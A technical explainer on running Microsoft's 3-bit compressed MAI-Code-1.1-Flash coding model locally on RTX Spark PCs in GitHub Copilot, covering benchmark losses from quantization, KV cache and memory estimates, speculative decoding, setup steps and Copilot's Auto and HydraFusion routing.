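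In the most relevant tests, Kim evaluated Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE. DeepSWE has 113 long software tasks from 91 projects in five languages. An agent averages about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes per task, and the median context is 92K tokens. Kim ran the full 16-bit model and three compressed versions in the same harness, Anthropic's Claude Code, with one attempt at each DeepSWE task and three at each of 82 Terminal-Bench tasks.

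The full model solved 44 of the DeepSWE tasks and scored 62.6% on Terminal-Bench. The 3-bit version solved 47 and scored 63.8%, the 2.5-bit version solved 46 and scored 60.2%, and the 2-bit version solved 33 and scored 52.4%. A model can therefore lose four-fifths of its size and still do long coding tasks about as well as before.

However, Kim also collected results for earlier compressed versions of the same model, and most of those near 3 bits did much worse. The table shows a selection. The results for NariQ, Kim's method, come from Kim's tests, and the others come from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models. Each percentage compares a compressed file with the full model in the same harness.

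| Compressed file | Bits per weight | DeepSWE tasks solved, relative to full model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 score, relative to full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsloth UD-Q3_K_XL | 3.80 | 93% | 96% |
| GSQ-RCO IQ3_S | 3.50 | 88% | 93% |
| NariQ 3.0 | 3.00 | 107% | 102% |
| GSQ-RCO IQ3_XXS | 3.00 | 63% | 87% |
| EXL3 "2.20" | 2.91 | 24% | 73% |
| Unsloth UD-Q2_K_XL | 2.85 | 72% | 90% |

Of two files with exactly 3 bits per weight, one solved 107% as many DeepSWE tasks as the full model and the other solved 63% as many. Differences between the harnesses may explain some of this gap, but hardly all of it. At this size, quality depends heavily on the compression method, so Microsoft's figure of 3.07 bits is a poor guide to how much ability the model lost.

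The measured loss from compression also depends on the benchmark. The weaker 3-bit file, GSQ-RCO IQ3_XXS, came within a point of the full model on AIME, kept 87% of the full model's score on Terminal-Bench and solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks. Small errors have more chances to add up in a long task because each step builds on the ones before it. Microsoft's claim covers Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, and the cloud model averages only about 8,600 tokens on the SWE-Bench tasks it completes. A compressed model could be comparable to the full one on both benchmarks and still do noticeably worse in a session that fills much of its 256K context window.

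Kim's 3-bit version scored 1.2 points above the full model on Terminal-Bench, but the standard error was 3.5 points, so the test could have missed a real loss of several points. If Microsoft ran Terminal-Bench only once or twice, its comparison would be no more precise. Kim also tested only one model, which is not a mixture of experts and so doesn't have the problem of rarely used experts.

A second test suggests some loss of performance on one of Microsoft's own benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1. In *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, Migdał ran the same Qwen model on all 89 tasks in August 2026. A 17 GB version, nominally 4-bit, matched the full 55 GB model. A 10.7 GB version did noticeably worse, and it wrote about a quarter more tokens than the full model on tasks that both solved. Its publisher, Unsloth, labels it 2-bit, but its size works out to about 3.1 bits per weight, which is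 almost the same reduction as Microsoft's.

Below that, Migdał found that quality collapsed. Two nominally 1-bit versions did no better than random guessing on graduate-level science questions. Other methods can go lower without such a collapse. *Bonsai 27B mlx 1bit* reports keeping 89.5% of a model's average score at 1.125 bits per weight.

Two models with equal scores can still work differently. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding models on 115 competition problems, three times each, with a tool for running their programs. It compared the 16-bit models with 4-bit versions made by two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, and found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. The largest drop was from 13.9% to 10.7%, for a model with 32 billion weights compressed with AWQ.

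The smallest model's behavior changed a great deal, though. At 16 bits, it solved 27 problems, 17 without running any code and 10 with the tool. After compression with AWQ, it solved nearly as many, 25, but needed feedback from the tool for all of them. Another model, Devstral, used the tool less after compression.

These were 4-bit versions of older models, and they all solved few of the problems, so the study is not a basis for predicting how 3-bit weights affected MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. But it does suggest that a developer comparing the local and cloud versions could check how many steps and tokens each one needs.

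Microsoft could have lowered the risk by using 4 bits. In a format like NVFP4, which uses 4.5 bits per weight including its scales, the model would take about 78 GB. That would fit on a PC with 128 GB of memory, but it would leave 50 GB free instead of 75 GB. Other programs share that space with the KV cache, the working memory that grows with the length of the text. Vijayan and colleagues mention longer contexts as one benefit of using fewer bits.

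Another publisher, Interfaze, recommends a similarly compressed model only when memory is the main constraint. Its *Step 3.7 Flash GGUF* listing includes a version of a model from the Chinese company StepFun reduced from 394 GB to 76 GB, again about 3.1 bits per weight. The listing describes a 112 GB version, at about 4.5 bits, as balancing quality and size.

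## How fast it runs and which machines can run it

The compressed weights take up 53 GB, but Microsoft AI recommends a device with more than 120 GB of RAM. The rest is for the model's working data, the software that runs it, Windows and the developer's other programs. The model's speed depends largely on how fast the chip can fetch weights from memory, because it needs billions of them for every token it writes. On a PC with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip, Vijayan and colleagues measured a median of 51.12 tokens per second with a 120K-token input.

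### What the KV cache stores

In the attention step, each layer of the model compares a new token with earlier ones. For each earlier token, the layer uses a *key* vector, which determines how relevant that token is to the new one, and a *value* vector, which holds the information to mix in. These vectors don't change as the text grows, so the computer stores them in the *key-value (KV) cache* instead of recalculating them for each new token. When the model edits report.py in the sales-report job, it uses the file's stored keys and values.

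The size of the cache depends on the number of tokens $n$ and on the design of the model:

$$\text{bytes} = 2 \, h \, d \, b \, \left(L_{\text{global}} \, n + L_{\text{local}} \min(n, w)\right)$$

The 2 counts the key vector and the value vector. Each layer stores $h$ such pairs per token, with $d$ numbers in each vector and $b$ bytes per number. The $L_{\text{global}}$ layers keep these pairs for the whole text, and the $L_{\text{local}}$ layers keep them for only the latest $w$ tokens.

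Microsoft AI gives $h$ = 8, $d$ = 128 and $w$ = 512 for the MAI-Base-1 family, with five local layers for each global one. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, a layer needs 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes for each token it keeps. The coding model's number of layers is not public, so the table uses the family's 36-layer and 42-layer test models. The last row shows the result without local layers.

| Illustrative configuration | Cache at 120K tokens | Cache at 256K tokens |
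|---|---|---|
| 36 layers, 6 of them global | 3.0 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 42 layers, 7 of them global | 3.5 GB | 7.6 GB |
| 42 layers, all global | 20.6 GB | 45.1 GB |

If the coding model uses the family's attention pattern, which includes local layers, its cache is much smaller than its weights, even at the full context window. Without the local layers, the cache would take up nearly as much memory as the weights. Storing the cache at 8 bits per number would halve its size in either case.

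### Why a 53 GB model needs a 128 GB PC

Microsoft AI does not break down its recommendation of more than 120 GB, but tests on similar machines allow a rough estimate.

Microsoft's *Qwen3.8-27B on a Lenovo laptop* (2026) describes an employee's test of that model on an RTX Spark laptop. Once loaded with a small helper model that speeds up writing, Qwen3.8-27B occupied about 25 GB of memory, 6 GB more than its 19.1 GB of weights. In *Using GitHub Copilot with a (free) local LLM* (2026), Niehaus set up MAI-Code-1.1-Flash in a virtual machine (a simulated PC) with 128 GB of memory. Copilot found 102 GB available, so Windows and other programs were already using about 26 GB.

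| Use of memory | Estimate at full context |
|---|---|
| Weights | 53 GB |
| KV cache, 42-layer configuration | 7.6 GB |
| Helper model and runtime software | 6 GB |
| Windows and other programs | 26 GB |
| Total | about 93 GB |

Copilot also leaves a margin, and in Niehaus's setup it limited the model to about 82 GB, or 80% of the available memory. The first three items in the table total about 67 GB, so they would need 83 GB of available memory under the same rule. With 26 GB in use elsewhere, the PC would need about 109 GB in total. A 96 GB machine would fall short, and the next common size is 128 GB.

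This estimate assumes one session with the full context window. A developer can manage with less memory by using a shorter context or closing other programs, but running two agents at once requires a second cache.

A PC with 64 GB is too small for this arrangement at any context length. Even if Windows and everything else used only 8 GB, 80% of the remaining 56 GB would be 45 GB, which is less than the weights alone take up.

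RTX Spark PCs also limit how much memory the graphics chip can use. They have *unified memory*, a single pool that the processor and graphics chip share, and a setting in Nvidia's app reserves part of it for graphics. On the 64 GB Lenovo laptop, the setting reserved about 34 GB, and Windows could make roughly 11 GB more available to the graphics chip. Owners of 128 GB machines may need to increase the reserved amount to fit the whole model in it, then restart for the change to take effect.

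### Reading the prompt

A model first reads the prompt, filling the KV cache, and then writes its answer one token at a time. These two phases run at very different speeds.

Reading is faster than writing because all the prompt's tokens are available at the start. The chip can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for hundreds or thousands of tokens. When writing, it has to fetch the active weights again for each new token, because a token can't be computed until the previous one is finished. Bartlett (2026), in *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting*, measured the difference on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a graphics card for home PCs. A model with 27 billion weights read a 4,100-token prompt at 1,540 tokens per second and wrote at about 44, so reading was about 35 times as fast.

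Microsoft's 51.12 tokens per second must be a writing speed. At that rate, it would take 39 minutes just to read a 120K-token prompt.

Long prompts still cause a noticeable wait on a laptop. *Qwen3-Coder 30B on a Surface Laptop Ultra* (Wiggers, 2026) tested another coding model on Microsoft's new laptop and repeated two benchmarks from the Lenovo test. Both machines had the same RTX Spark chip and 64 GB of memory.

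| Measurement | Qwen3-Coder 30B on the Surface | Qwen3.8-27B on the Lenovo |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, short prompt | 90.9 tokens/s | 44.7 tokens/s |
| Writing, prompt of about 100K tokens | 19.7 tokens/s | 44.3 tokens/s |
| Reading the long prompt | 687 tokens/s | 1,033 tokens/s |
| Wait before the first token of the answer | 146 seconds | about 97 seconds, from the reading speed |

If MAI-Code-1.1-Flash processes text at a similar speed, a developer who gives it 120K tokens of new text will wait two to three minutes for the first word. The chip's advertised computing power is a poor guide to this wait. Nvidia rates RTX Spark at 1 petaflop, or a million billion operations per second. Processing 120K tokens with 5 billion active weights takes about 1.2 million billion operations, plus those for attention, so at the advertised rate the main part of the work would take just over a second, far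 less time than either model in the table took.

In an agent session, the full wait should come only once. Most of the text the harness sends at each step is unchanged, so the software can keep the cache and read only what is new. The Lenovo test recorded 33 minutes of a coding agent's work, with 45 requests and 2.3 million input tokens, 92% of which were already in the cache. At 1,033 tokens per second, reading all the tokens would have taken 37 minutes, while reading the uncached 8% would take about three.

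This works only while the beginning of the text stays the same. If Copilot compresses the history of a long session, for example, the model has to read the new version from the point where it first differs.

### Writing speed and memory bandwidth

*Memory bandwidth* is the amount of data a chip can fetch from memory per second. Dividing it by the data needed for each token gives an upper limit on writing speed:

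$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{bandwidth}}{\text{weights read per token} + \text{KV cache read per token}}$$

Classmethod's *I compared three types of speculative decoding* gives an example for DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer for AI developers with a memory bandwidth of 273 GB per second. A dense model with 30 billion weights takes up about 15 GB at 4 bits per weight. The computer has to read all of it for every token, so the model can't generate more than about 18 tokens per second.

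For each token it generates, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash reads only its 5 billion active weights, about 1.9 GB at 3.07 bits each. A dense model of the same total size would have to read all 53 GB, which would limit it to about six tokens per second on RTX Spark.

The RTX Spark laptops in both tests use LPDDR5X-9400 memory, which makes 9,400 million transfers per second on each data line. With 256 data lines, the number in DGX Spark, it can transfer about 301 GB per second. Dividing that by 1.9 GB gives a limit of about 157 tokens per second, three times Microsoft's measured speed.

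Much of the gap comes from the length of the input. At 120K tokens, the 42-layer configuration also has to read about 3.5 GB of KV cache for each new token, which is more than the weights. That lowers the limit to 55 tokens per second, and 51.12 tokens per second is 92% of it.

The true limit is probably lower, because 3.07 bits is an average over the whole file and the shared weights are the most likely to use more bits than that. They make up more than half of the active weights if the earlier estimate of 2.9 billion is right. The table shows how their precision would change the limit.

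| Precision of the shared weights | Weights read per token | Limit with a short text | Limit at 120K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.07 bits, like the rest | 1.9 GB | 157 tokens/s | 55 tokens/s |
| 4 bits | 2.3 GB | 134 tokens/s | 52 tokens/s |
| 8 bits | 3.7 GB | 82 tokens/s | 42 tokens/s |
| 16 bits | 6.5 GB | 46 tokens/s | 30 tokens/s |

Microsoft's measured speed would exceed the limit if the shared weights were stored at 8 or 16 bits. At 4 bits, it would be 98% of the limit, which is implausibly high for real software. So either the cache is smaller than in this configuration, for instance because Microsoft stores it at 8 bits, or the model generates more than one token each time it reads the weights.

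### Speculative decoding

Writing several tokens per reading of the weights is possible with *speculative decoding*. A small, fast *draft model* guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses at once. *Exploring Speculative Decoding in vLLM on AMD GPUs* (vLLM, 2026) describes the cycle, which might go like this when the model adds the missing import to export.py:

1. The draft model proposes four tokens: "import", "json", a line break and "import".
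2. The main model processes the four proposals in a single pass, as if they were part of a prompt. This gives its own prediction for each position and for the one after.
3. The software compares the two. The main model agrees with the first three tokens but predicts "def" instead of the second "import".
4. The software keeps the first three tokens, adds "def" and discards the wrong guess. The draft model then continues from there.

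The computer has produced four tokens in one pass of the main model instead of four. The output is the same as the main model would have written alone, because no token stays in the text unless the main model would have chosen it. (When a model picks its tokens partly at random, a probability test replaces the exact comparison and preserves the odds of each token.)

The gain depends on how often the guesses are right. If the main model accepts each proposed token with probability $a$, independently of the others, and the draft model proposes $k$ tokens at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is

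$$\frac{1 - a^{k+1}}{1 - a}$$

With four guesses and an acceptance rate of 80%, that comes to 3.4 tokens per pass. At 50%, it is only 1.9.

For a dense model, checking extra tokens adds little time, since the main model reads the same weights for one token as for five. Without drafting, a model with 19.1 GB of weights could write at most about 16 tokens per second on RTX Spark, but the Lenovo laptop reached 44.7 with drafting.

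A mixture of experts gains less from speculative decoding because each token in the batch can need different experts, so the computer has to fetch more weights (Finn, 2026, *The economics of speculative decoding*). If five tokens each select 8 of 512 experts at random, they will need about 39 different experts in each layer, almost five times as many as one token needs. With the shared weights at 4 bits and a 120K-token text, a pass would read about 8.9 GB instead of 5.8 GB. At the average of 3.4 tokens per pass, the model would run about 2.2 times as fast. With a short text, it would run only about 1.4 times as fast, because the extra experts would make up a larger share of the data read. Tokens in the same piece of code probably share more experts than randomly selected ones would, which would raise both speedups, but running the draft model would lower them.

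*MiMo-V2.5 + DFlash speculative decoding on a 2× DGX Spark pair*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, reports a similar gain for a much larger mixture-of-experts model from Xiaomi. Drafting raised the model's speed from 22.3 tokens per second to 27.6 on prose, 45.4 on code and 66.9 on JSON, a rigid data format. The method works well on code because much of it is predictable, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names.

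### Does Microsoft's figure include it?

Microsoft's 51.12 tokens per second probably includes speculative decoding. The summary of Vijayan and colleagues' post credits "low-bit quantization and speculative decoding" with bringing coding AI to RTX Spark PCs, and the post gives the speed for "our measured configuration". The bandwidth limits also make that speed hard to reach without speculative decoding, unless the KV cache is smaller than estimated. If the shared weights were stored at 4 bits and the cache at 8, the limit at 120K tokens would be about 75 tokens per second, and good software could reach 51 without speculative decoding.

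Whether the figure includes drafting matters to anyone who runs the model in other software. If it does, a developer who loads only the main model could get perhaps half the speed on the same PC. The speed would also vary with the task, so the model might generate code faster than the explanation that follows it.

Microsoft's figure is good for such a long input. Qwen3-Coder 30B was much faster than that on short prompts, but it slowed to 19.7 tokens per second at 100K tokens in Wiggers's test, which used no drafting. Wiggers attributes the drop to the growing cache. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash would avoid most of this slowdown if five of every six layers keep only 512 tokens.

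### How long a task takes

At 51.12 tokens per second, a short edit of 600 tokens takes about 12 seconds. The cloud model averages 8,600 tokens per completed SWE-Bench Verified task, which would take 2.8 minutes at that speed. Microsoft's model card gives an average of 17,000 tokens for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which would take 5.5 minutes.

These times don't include reading the prompt or running tools. A test suite that takes a minute will take that long with any model, and an agent may run it several times. But most bug fixes need far less than 120K tokens of context, so the model should write faster than it did in Microsoft's measurement.

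The token averages come from the full-precision model. If the compressed version uses a quarter more tokens, as one similarly compressed Qwen model did in Migdał's tests, the average SWE-Bench time would rise from 2.8 to 3.5 minutes.

A few minutes is acceptable for a job that a developer hands over and checks later, but slow for someone who wants to watch each step. Local models also handle parallel work less well than a cloud service. In the Lenovo test, the laptop suited one agent session at a time because additional agents had to wait.

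Heat did not slow that laptop down during three hours of agent work. The model's writing speed held steady at about 27 tokens per second, while the graphics chip used an average of 41 watts and peaked at 67 °C. The tester used a pre-release machine that Lenovo had supplied to Microsoft, so retail laptops may differ slightly.

### RTX Spark PCs

Nikoletich and Schaefer write that Microsoft is enabling local coding in Copilot on RTX Spark PCs. The RTX Spark chip combines a CPU of up to 20 cores with an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, and the two share memory.

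Microsoft sells two machines with it. The Surface Laptop Ultra is a 15-inch touchscreen laptop with up to 128 GB of unified memory. The Surface RTX Spark Dev Box is a small desktop computer for developers. Microsoft lists it with 128 GB and preinstalls a version of Windows set up for programming.

An RTX Spark label doesn't guarantee that a PC can run MAI-Code-1.1-Flash well, because the amount of memory varies. The Surface Laptop Ultra that Wiggers tested had 64 GB, half of what the model needs for comfortable use. Lenovo's Yoga 9n laptop comes with 64 GB, or with 32 GB and a slower version of the chip. The owner can change the graphics setting in an app, but not the total amount of memory.

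The smaller machines can still run other coding models. Qwen3-Coder 30B and a cache for 102,400 tokens together took up about 29 GB on Wiggers's laptop, which fit within the memory reserved for graphics.

### Project Zenith

Microsoft has a broader category of developer PCs called Project Zenith. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Project Zenith puts large AI models directly on developer PCs*, these machines come with programming tools installed and must have at least 64 GB of unified memory with at least 250 GB per second of bandwidth. The first ones use AMD's Ryzen AI Halo.

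Microsoft designed the category to run models with more than 30 billion weights. Many of those models can run in 64 GB of memory, but MAI-Code-1.1-Flash needs more.

A Zenith PC with 128 GB would meet Microsoft's recommendation. At the minimum bandwidth, it could generate at most about 46 tokens per second with a 120K-token text and no drafting, compared with 55 for RTX Spark under the same assumptions. The actual difference could be larger because Microsoft tuned the model for Nvidia's chip.

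### Desktop PCs with separate graphics cards

Many developers already have a desktop PC with plenty of main memory and a graphics card with its own memory. A 16 GB card can't hold the model, so the software has to keep most of the weights in main memory.

The mixture-of-experts design makes it more practical to split the model between a graphics card and main memory. The card could hold the shared weights and the KV cache, which together need about 9 GB at full context if the shared weights use 4 bits. The experts could stay in main memory, and the processor would read only about 0.8 GB of them per token. Speed would depend on how well the software divides the work, and an ordinary desktop's main memory is much slower than a graphics card's.

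Two developers tried such machines in November 2026. El Bruno (2026), in *Local AI in GitHub Copilot*, used a computer with hundreds of gigabytes of main memory and four Nvidia T4s, older data-center cards with 16 GB each, or 64 GB in total. The model still failed to start because the software could not allocate memory for the KV cache. Copilot had set the context to its full length of about 262,000 tokens.

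The estimates above are consistent with this failure. The weights and a 7.6 GB cache would fill about 60 GB of the 64 GB, and each card also needs space for intermediate results. At 32,768 tokens, one of the settings El Bruno suggests, the cache would shrink to about 1 GB.

The model ran after El Bruno moved the cache to main memory, let the software assign layers to the cards, and reduced the context, but it took 95 seconds to answer a greeting. It's unclear which change got the model running or how much each one slowed it. El Bruno presents the result as a working setup, not a speed benchmark, but an agent that took that long over every step would be too slow for interactive work.

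Lowering the context limit could make an agent lose its instructions without the developer noticing. When a prompt is too long, Ollama, the program Wiggers used to run Qwen3-Coder, cuts it to about half of the context window and records this only in its server log. Developers who lower the limit may want to check how their software handles longer prompts.

Niehaus first tried to install the model on a Lenovo ThinkStation P620 workstation with an Nvidia GeForce RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range card for home PCs. The last step, downloading the model, failed because the machine ran Windows Server 2025, which lacks the support Copilot needs. Niehaus used the workstation for other virtual machines and did not want to replace its operating system, so the model had to run in a virtual machine too.

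That meant taking the graphics card away from the main system and assigning it to the virtual one. Niehaus first installed an older card so that the workstation would still have a display. The driver in the virtual machine then reported that it could not find enough free resources, and Niehaus had to restart again and change a setting to fix this. Three hours after starting, Niehaus was back at the first step of the installation.

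Another problem would also affect ordinary Windows PCs. Copilot runs the model through a separate program, llama.cpp. The copy Niehaus installed with Windows's package manager lacked the files for CUDA, Nvidia's system for computing on its cards, so it detected the card only through Vulkan, a more general graphics interface. Niehaus had to download the matching CUDA files and add them by hand, and expects to do this again after every update.

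## How GitHub Copilot and Windows use the local model

A developer with a suitable PC can now run MAI-Code-1.1-Flash in GitHub Copilot, either by selecting it or by letting Copilot choose between it and the cloud models. Both options are experimental. Automatic selection does less than Microsoft described in October, when it presented local models as the next step for HydraFusion, GitHub's system for choosing and combining models.

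### Setup in the Copilot app

The GitHub Copilot app is a desktop program for working with coding agents. It uses cloud models by default and needs extra software to run a local one. Niehaus followed GitHub's instructions, with small changes, in November:

1. Install the Copilot app and sign in to GitHub.
2. Install llama.cpp, the program that loads the weights and calculates the tokens. RTX Spark PCs need the build for Arm processors, and most desktop PCs need the one for x64.
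3. Set the Windows environment variable LLAMACPP_SERVER_PATH to the location of the file llama-server.exe, so that the app can find it.
4. In the app's settings, open the list of model providers, select "Add provider" and choose Windows ML.
5. Check the memory limit, which was 80% of the available memory in Niehaus's case.
6. Open the list of models and download MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

The model needs up to 75.5 GB with the full context window, according to *깃허브 코파일럿, 윈도우서 로컬 모델 쓴다…기기용이 터미널 평가서 클라우드판 앞질렀다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report on Microsoft's October figures. That is more than the 67 GB estimated earlier from the sizes of the parts. The higher figure raises the estimate for the whole PC, which accounts for the 80% limit and Niehaus's other programs, from 109 GB to about 120 GB, the amount Microsoft AI recommends.

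### Visual Studio Code and the command line

In Visual Studio Code, the local model has its own tab, "On This Device", in the model menu. The user installs llama.cpp, enters its location in the editor's settings and turns on an experimental option, `chat.copilot.localModel.enabled`. A download button then appears next to the model. According to Visual Studio Code's *AI language models in VS Code*, the download is 52.8 GB and setup needs 54.8 GB of free disk space. Loading the model into memory can take a few minutes.

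The editor requires an Nvidia graphics chip with at least 96 GB of memory, and unified memory counts toward this. This is stricter than the requirement Niehaus met in the app, where he got as far as downloading the model with a mid-range graphics card that has far less memory of its own. Very few graphics cards have 96 GB, so most developers would need to buy a PC with unified memory.

Once the model is installed, the user can set its effort level to low, medium or high and choose a context size. A smaller context takes less memory, and the editor shows an estimate of the memory needed for each size. Only one local model can be loaded at a time, and only one editor window can use it at a time.

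The editor keeps the model in a folder that it shares with Copilot's other programs, including the command-line tool, so a developer doesn't have to download 53 GB twice. The command-line tool can also use models from separate programs such as Ollama or Microsoft's Foundry Local. GitHub's *Copilot CLI now supports BYOK and local models* (2026) introduced that option in April, six months before the PC version of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash existed. ("BYOK" stands for "bring your own key" and covers any model that the user supplies instead of GitHub.)

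### Which Windows versions and plans

The app's local models need Windows 11, and Niehaus found that they don't work on Windows Server 2025. Visual Studio Code's listed requirements are only the graphics chip and a recent llama.cpp build for the user's platform, not a specific version of Windows.

Running the local model in the editor requires a GitHub account with Copilot access, but the requirements don't specify a paid plan. Students may therefore be able to select the local model by name, which GitHub doesn't let them do with the cloud version, although few own a 128 GB PC.

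On Copilot's Business and Enterprise plans, an administrator has to allow preview features in the editor first. A company can also block llama.cpp, which prevents the model from starting.

The rules are looser for people who supply their own model. They can use the command-line tool without signing in to GitHub. They have to sign in to use the app, but they don't need a Copilot plan. GitHub set that rule before it added Windows ML to the app, so it may not cover MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

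### Did it arrive by the end of October?

It's unclear whether Microsoft kept its promise of experimental access by the end of October. On October 28, GitHub published release notes for the app (GitHub, 2026) and for Visual Studio Code (GitHub, 2026), but neither has a section on running models locally.

The app had the feature by November 14, when Niehaus described using it. By late November, the editor's documentation also covered the feature, which was still labeled "experimental". If Microsoft missed its date, it was probably late by two or three weeks at most.

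A more serious uncertainty is how long the feature will last. GitHub has announced plans to retire MAI-Code-1.1-Flash across Copilot on December 18, but a week after the announcement the editor's documentation still listed it as the current local model. If GitHub also removes the local version, the weights on a developer's disk should remain usable. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *微软宣布Copilot混合推理架构* (2026) that Copilot can connect to any local server that uses OpenAI's request format. The llama.cpp server uses this format, so the developer could run the model there and add it to Copilot as their own model.

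### How Auto chooses between the PC and the cloud

Copilot's router selects a model and appears in the model menu as "Auto". It uses the local model only if the user turns on "Use in Auto" in that model's settings. Even then, many requests go to the cloud.

Microsoft and GitHub have described what Auto takes into account, but not how much each factor counts:

- **The task.** Auto estimates how complex the request is.
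- **Availability.** It checks which models can respond at that moment.
- **The session so far.** In a longer session, it considers the context of the task and what is already in the cache.
- **The PC's speed.** If the local model runs too slowly, the menu shows "Too slow for Auto", although the user can still select it by name.

The cache matters because switching models mid-session can be slow. Suppose a cloud model has worked on a task until the text is 64K tokens long, and Auto then sends the next request to the PC. The local model has none of that text in its KV cache, so it has to read it all, which takes about 70 seconds at the 923.5 tokens per second that 송 reports for a prompt of this length. At 128K tokens, the speed falls to 769.8 tokens per second and the wait grows to almost three minutes.

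So it makes sense for Auto to keep a session where it began unless there is a good reason to move it. Even if the PC could handle a small question late in a long cloud session, moving the session may not be worth the wait.

Auto can also pass a request to the cloud if the local model fails, for example because another program is using the graphics memory, but only before the first output appears. This fallback doesn't help if the local model starts promptly but makes a bad edit. The developer then has to notice the mistake and either ask again or select a stronger model.

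Users can override Auto by selecting a model by name. Selecting the local model keeps the work on the PC's chip, and selecting a cloud model sends it to the cloud. Copilot labels each local answer "On-device" and shows a charge of 0 credits, its billing unit for AI use, so developers can check where their requests went. A company can set the default model for new conversations, but its developers can still switch to another model the company allows.

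### The dead-code cleanup, step by step

Microsoft's demonstration task, a search for unused code across a whole project, is a good example of work that could move between the PC and the cloud. The recording ends with a cleanup plan. If the developer used Auto and carried on from there, the session might go like this:

1. **The request.** The developer asks for a list of unused code, imports and feature flags. Auto might well choose the local model. The search involves reading many files, which uses a lot of tokens, and a mistake does little harm because the developer will review the plan before anything changes.
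2. **The search.** The harness runs search commands and opens files on the PC, and the local model reads the results. This could take dozens of steps. One model probably handles all of them, since GitHub (2026) describes Auto as selecting a model for each request and contrasts this with HydraFusion, which can use several models within a turn.
3. **The easy deletions.** The developer approves the plan and asks Copilot to remove the unused imports. The local model already has the files in its cache, so Auto has a reason to stay with it. The harness edits the files and runs the tests.
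4. **A difficult flag.** One feature flag turns out to affect code in eleven files, and the tests fail after the local model removes it. The developer asks for a fix. Auto might now choose a cloud model, or the developer might select one by name. The harness sends the cloud model the text of the session, which it has to read from the beginning, at the usual charge. The edits and tests still happen on the PC.
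5. **The summary.** The developer asks for a description of the changes. The local model could write it, but first it would have to read whatever the cloud model added. If its cache is still in memory, that might take a few seconds. If not, it has to read the whole session again.

The first three steps use most of the tokens in this session, so a developer could save a good deal of money even if the hardest part went to the cloud. But the local model might miss something in step 2, and a cloud model that takes over in step 4 would start from the same plan and might not check for omissions.

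### HydraFusion and its results

HydraFusion goes further than Auto because it can use more than one model for a single request. GitHub introduced it in September as a research preview. GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* describes three ways of working:

- **Single.** One model does the whole task.
- **Cascade.** A cheaper model makes the first attempt. A quality check either accepts the result or passes the task to a stronger model.
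- **Critique.** One model writes a draft, a model from a different family reviews it, and the first model revises it once.

Cascades save money only if the cheap model succeeds often enough. Let the strong model's cost for a task be 1, the cheap model's cost $d$, the cost of the check $j$ and the share of drafts that pass $p$. The average cost of a cascade is then

$$C = d + j + (1 - p)$$

The average cost is less than 1 whenever $p$ is greater than $d + j$. If the draft costs 0.2, the check costs 0.05 and 70% of drafts pass, the average is 0.55, a saving of 45%. A local model would reduce $d$ to zero, apart from electricity, and the average to 0.35. But failures would take longer, because the developer would wait several minutes for the PC's attempt and then again for the cloud model's.

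GitHub compared HydraFusion with Claude Opus 5, a large model from Anthropic, on three sets of coding tasks. GitHub built its own benchmark, CheckpointBench, from real Copilot sessions.

| Benchmark | Estimated cost compared with Opus 5 | Tasks solved compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67% lower | 4.9 points higher |
| DeepSWE | 36% lower | 1.5 points lower |
| CheckpointBench | 65% lower | 0.1 points lower |

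These results are probably somewhat optimistic. GitHub repeatedly adjusted HydraFusion's routing rules on the same three benchmarks and reported the best configuration. The saving was also much smaller on DeepSWE, which has the longest and hardest tasks. GitHub recommended the preview for well-defined tasks that fit in a single prompt and left longer conversations for later.

On October 28, GitHub merged HydraFusion and Auto into one product, Copilot Fusion. Users choose Standard, High or Max effort, and Copilot selects the models. GitHub (2026) reported that Fusion Max scored 60 on a coding index from the research firm Artificial Analysis. This was within two points of Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, running in Anthropic's own harness, and Fusion Max cost about half as much per task.

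In November, Fusion Max solved 71.2% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, a newer version of the benchmark. GitHub (2026) reported that this was 5.4 points ahead of both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model. This result is better evidence than the September results because the score is on a public leaderboard and the benchmark isn't one of the three GitHub named when it described tuning the system.

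The results show that choosing models task by task can work well when all of them run in the cloud. They aren't evidence about the local model, because Fusion Max gives priority to the most capable models, and a small model compressed to fit on a laptop is not one of them. The tests also didn't cover the problems that come with adding a PC, such as the long wait when a session moves to a machine with an empty cache.

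### How much local routing has shipped

In September, GitHub said its goal for HydraFusion was "automated semantic routing between local, cloud, and compound models", where a compound model is a combination of several models. In October, Nikoletich and Schaefer described orchestration across PCs and the cloud as the next step in that plan.

In the version that has shipped, Auto can send a whole request to the local model, and a cloud model can take over if the local one doesn't respond. There is no sign yet of a cascade, in which the local model makes the first attempt and a cloud model checks it, or of a critique, in which the two review each other's work. Neither GitHub's October announcement of Copilot Fusion nor the Fusion instructions in Visual Studio Code's documentation mention local models.

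Fusion is replacing Auto in the editor's menu for users who have turned on the `chat.copilot.dynamicAutoTiers.enabled` setting and whose accounts have access to Fusion. The documentation describes automatic use of the local model only for Auto, so developers who see Fusion in the menu may find that Copilot never picks their local model, even with "Use in Auto" turned on. Turning off `chat.copilot.dynamicAutoTiers.enabled` should bring Auto back. Developers can also select the local model by name, which doesn't depend on the router.

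GitHub has continued to add cloud models to Fusion. On November 17 it added MAI-Code-2, the successor to MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, to the Standard level. GitHub hasn't announced a local version of MAI-Code-2, but one might be a more natural candidate for Fusion than MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, which GitHub is about to retire.

### Where the model fits in Windows

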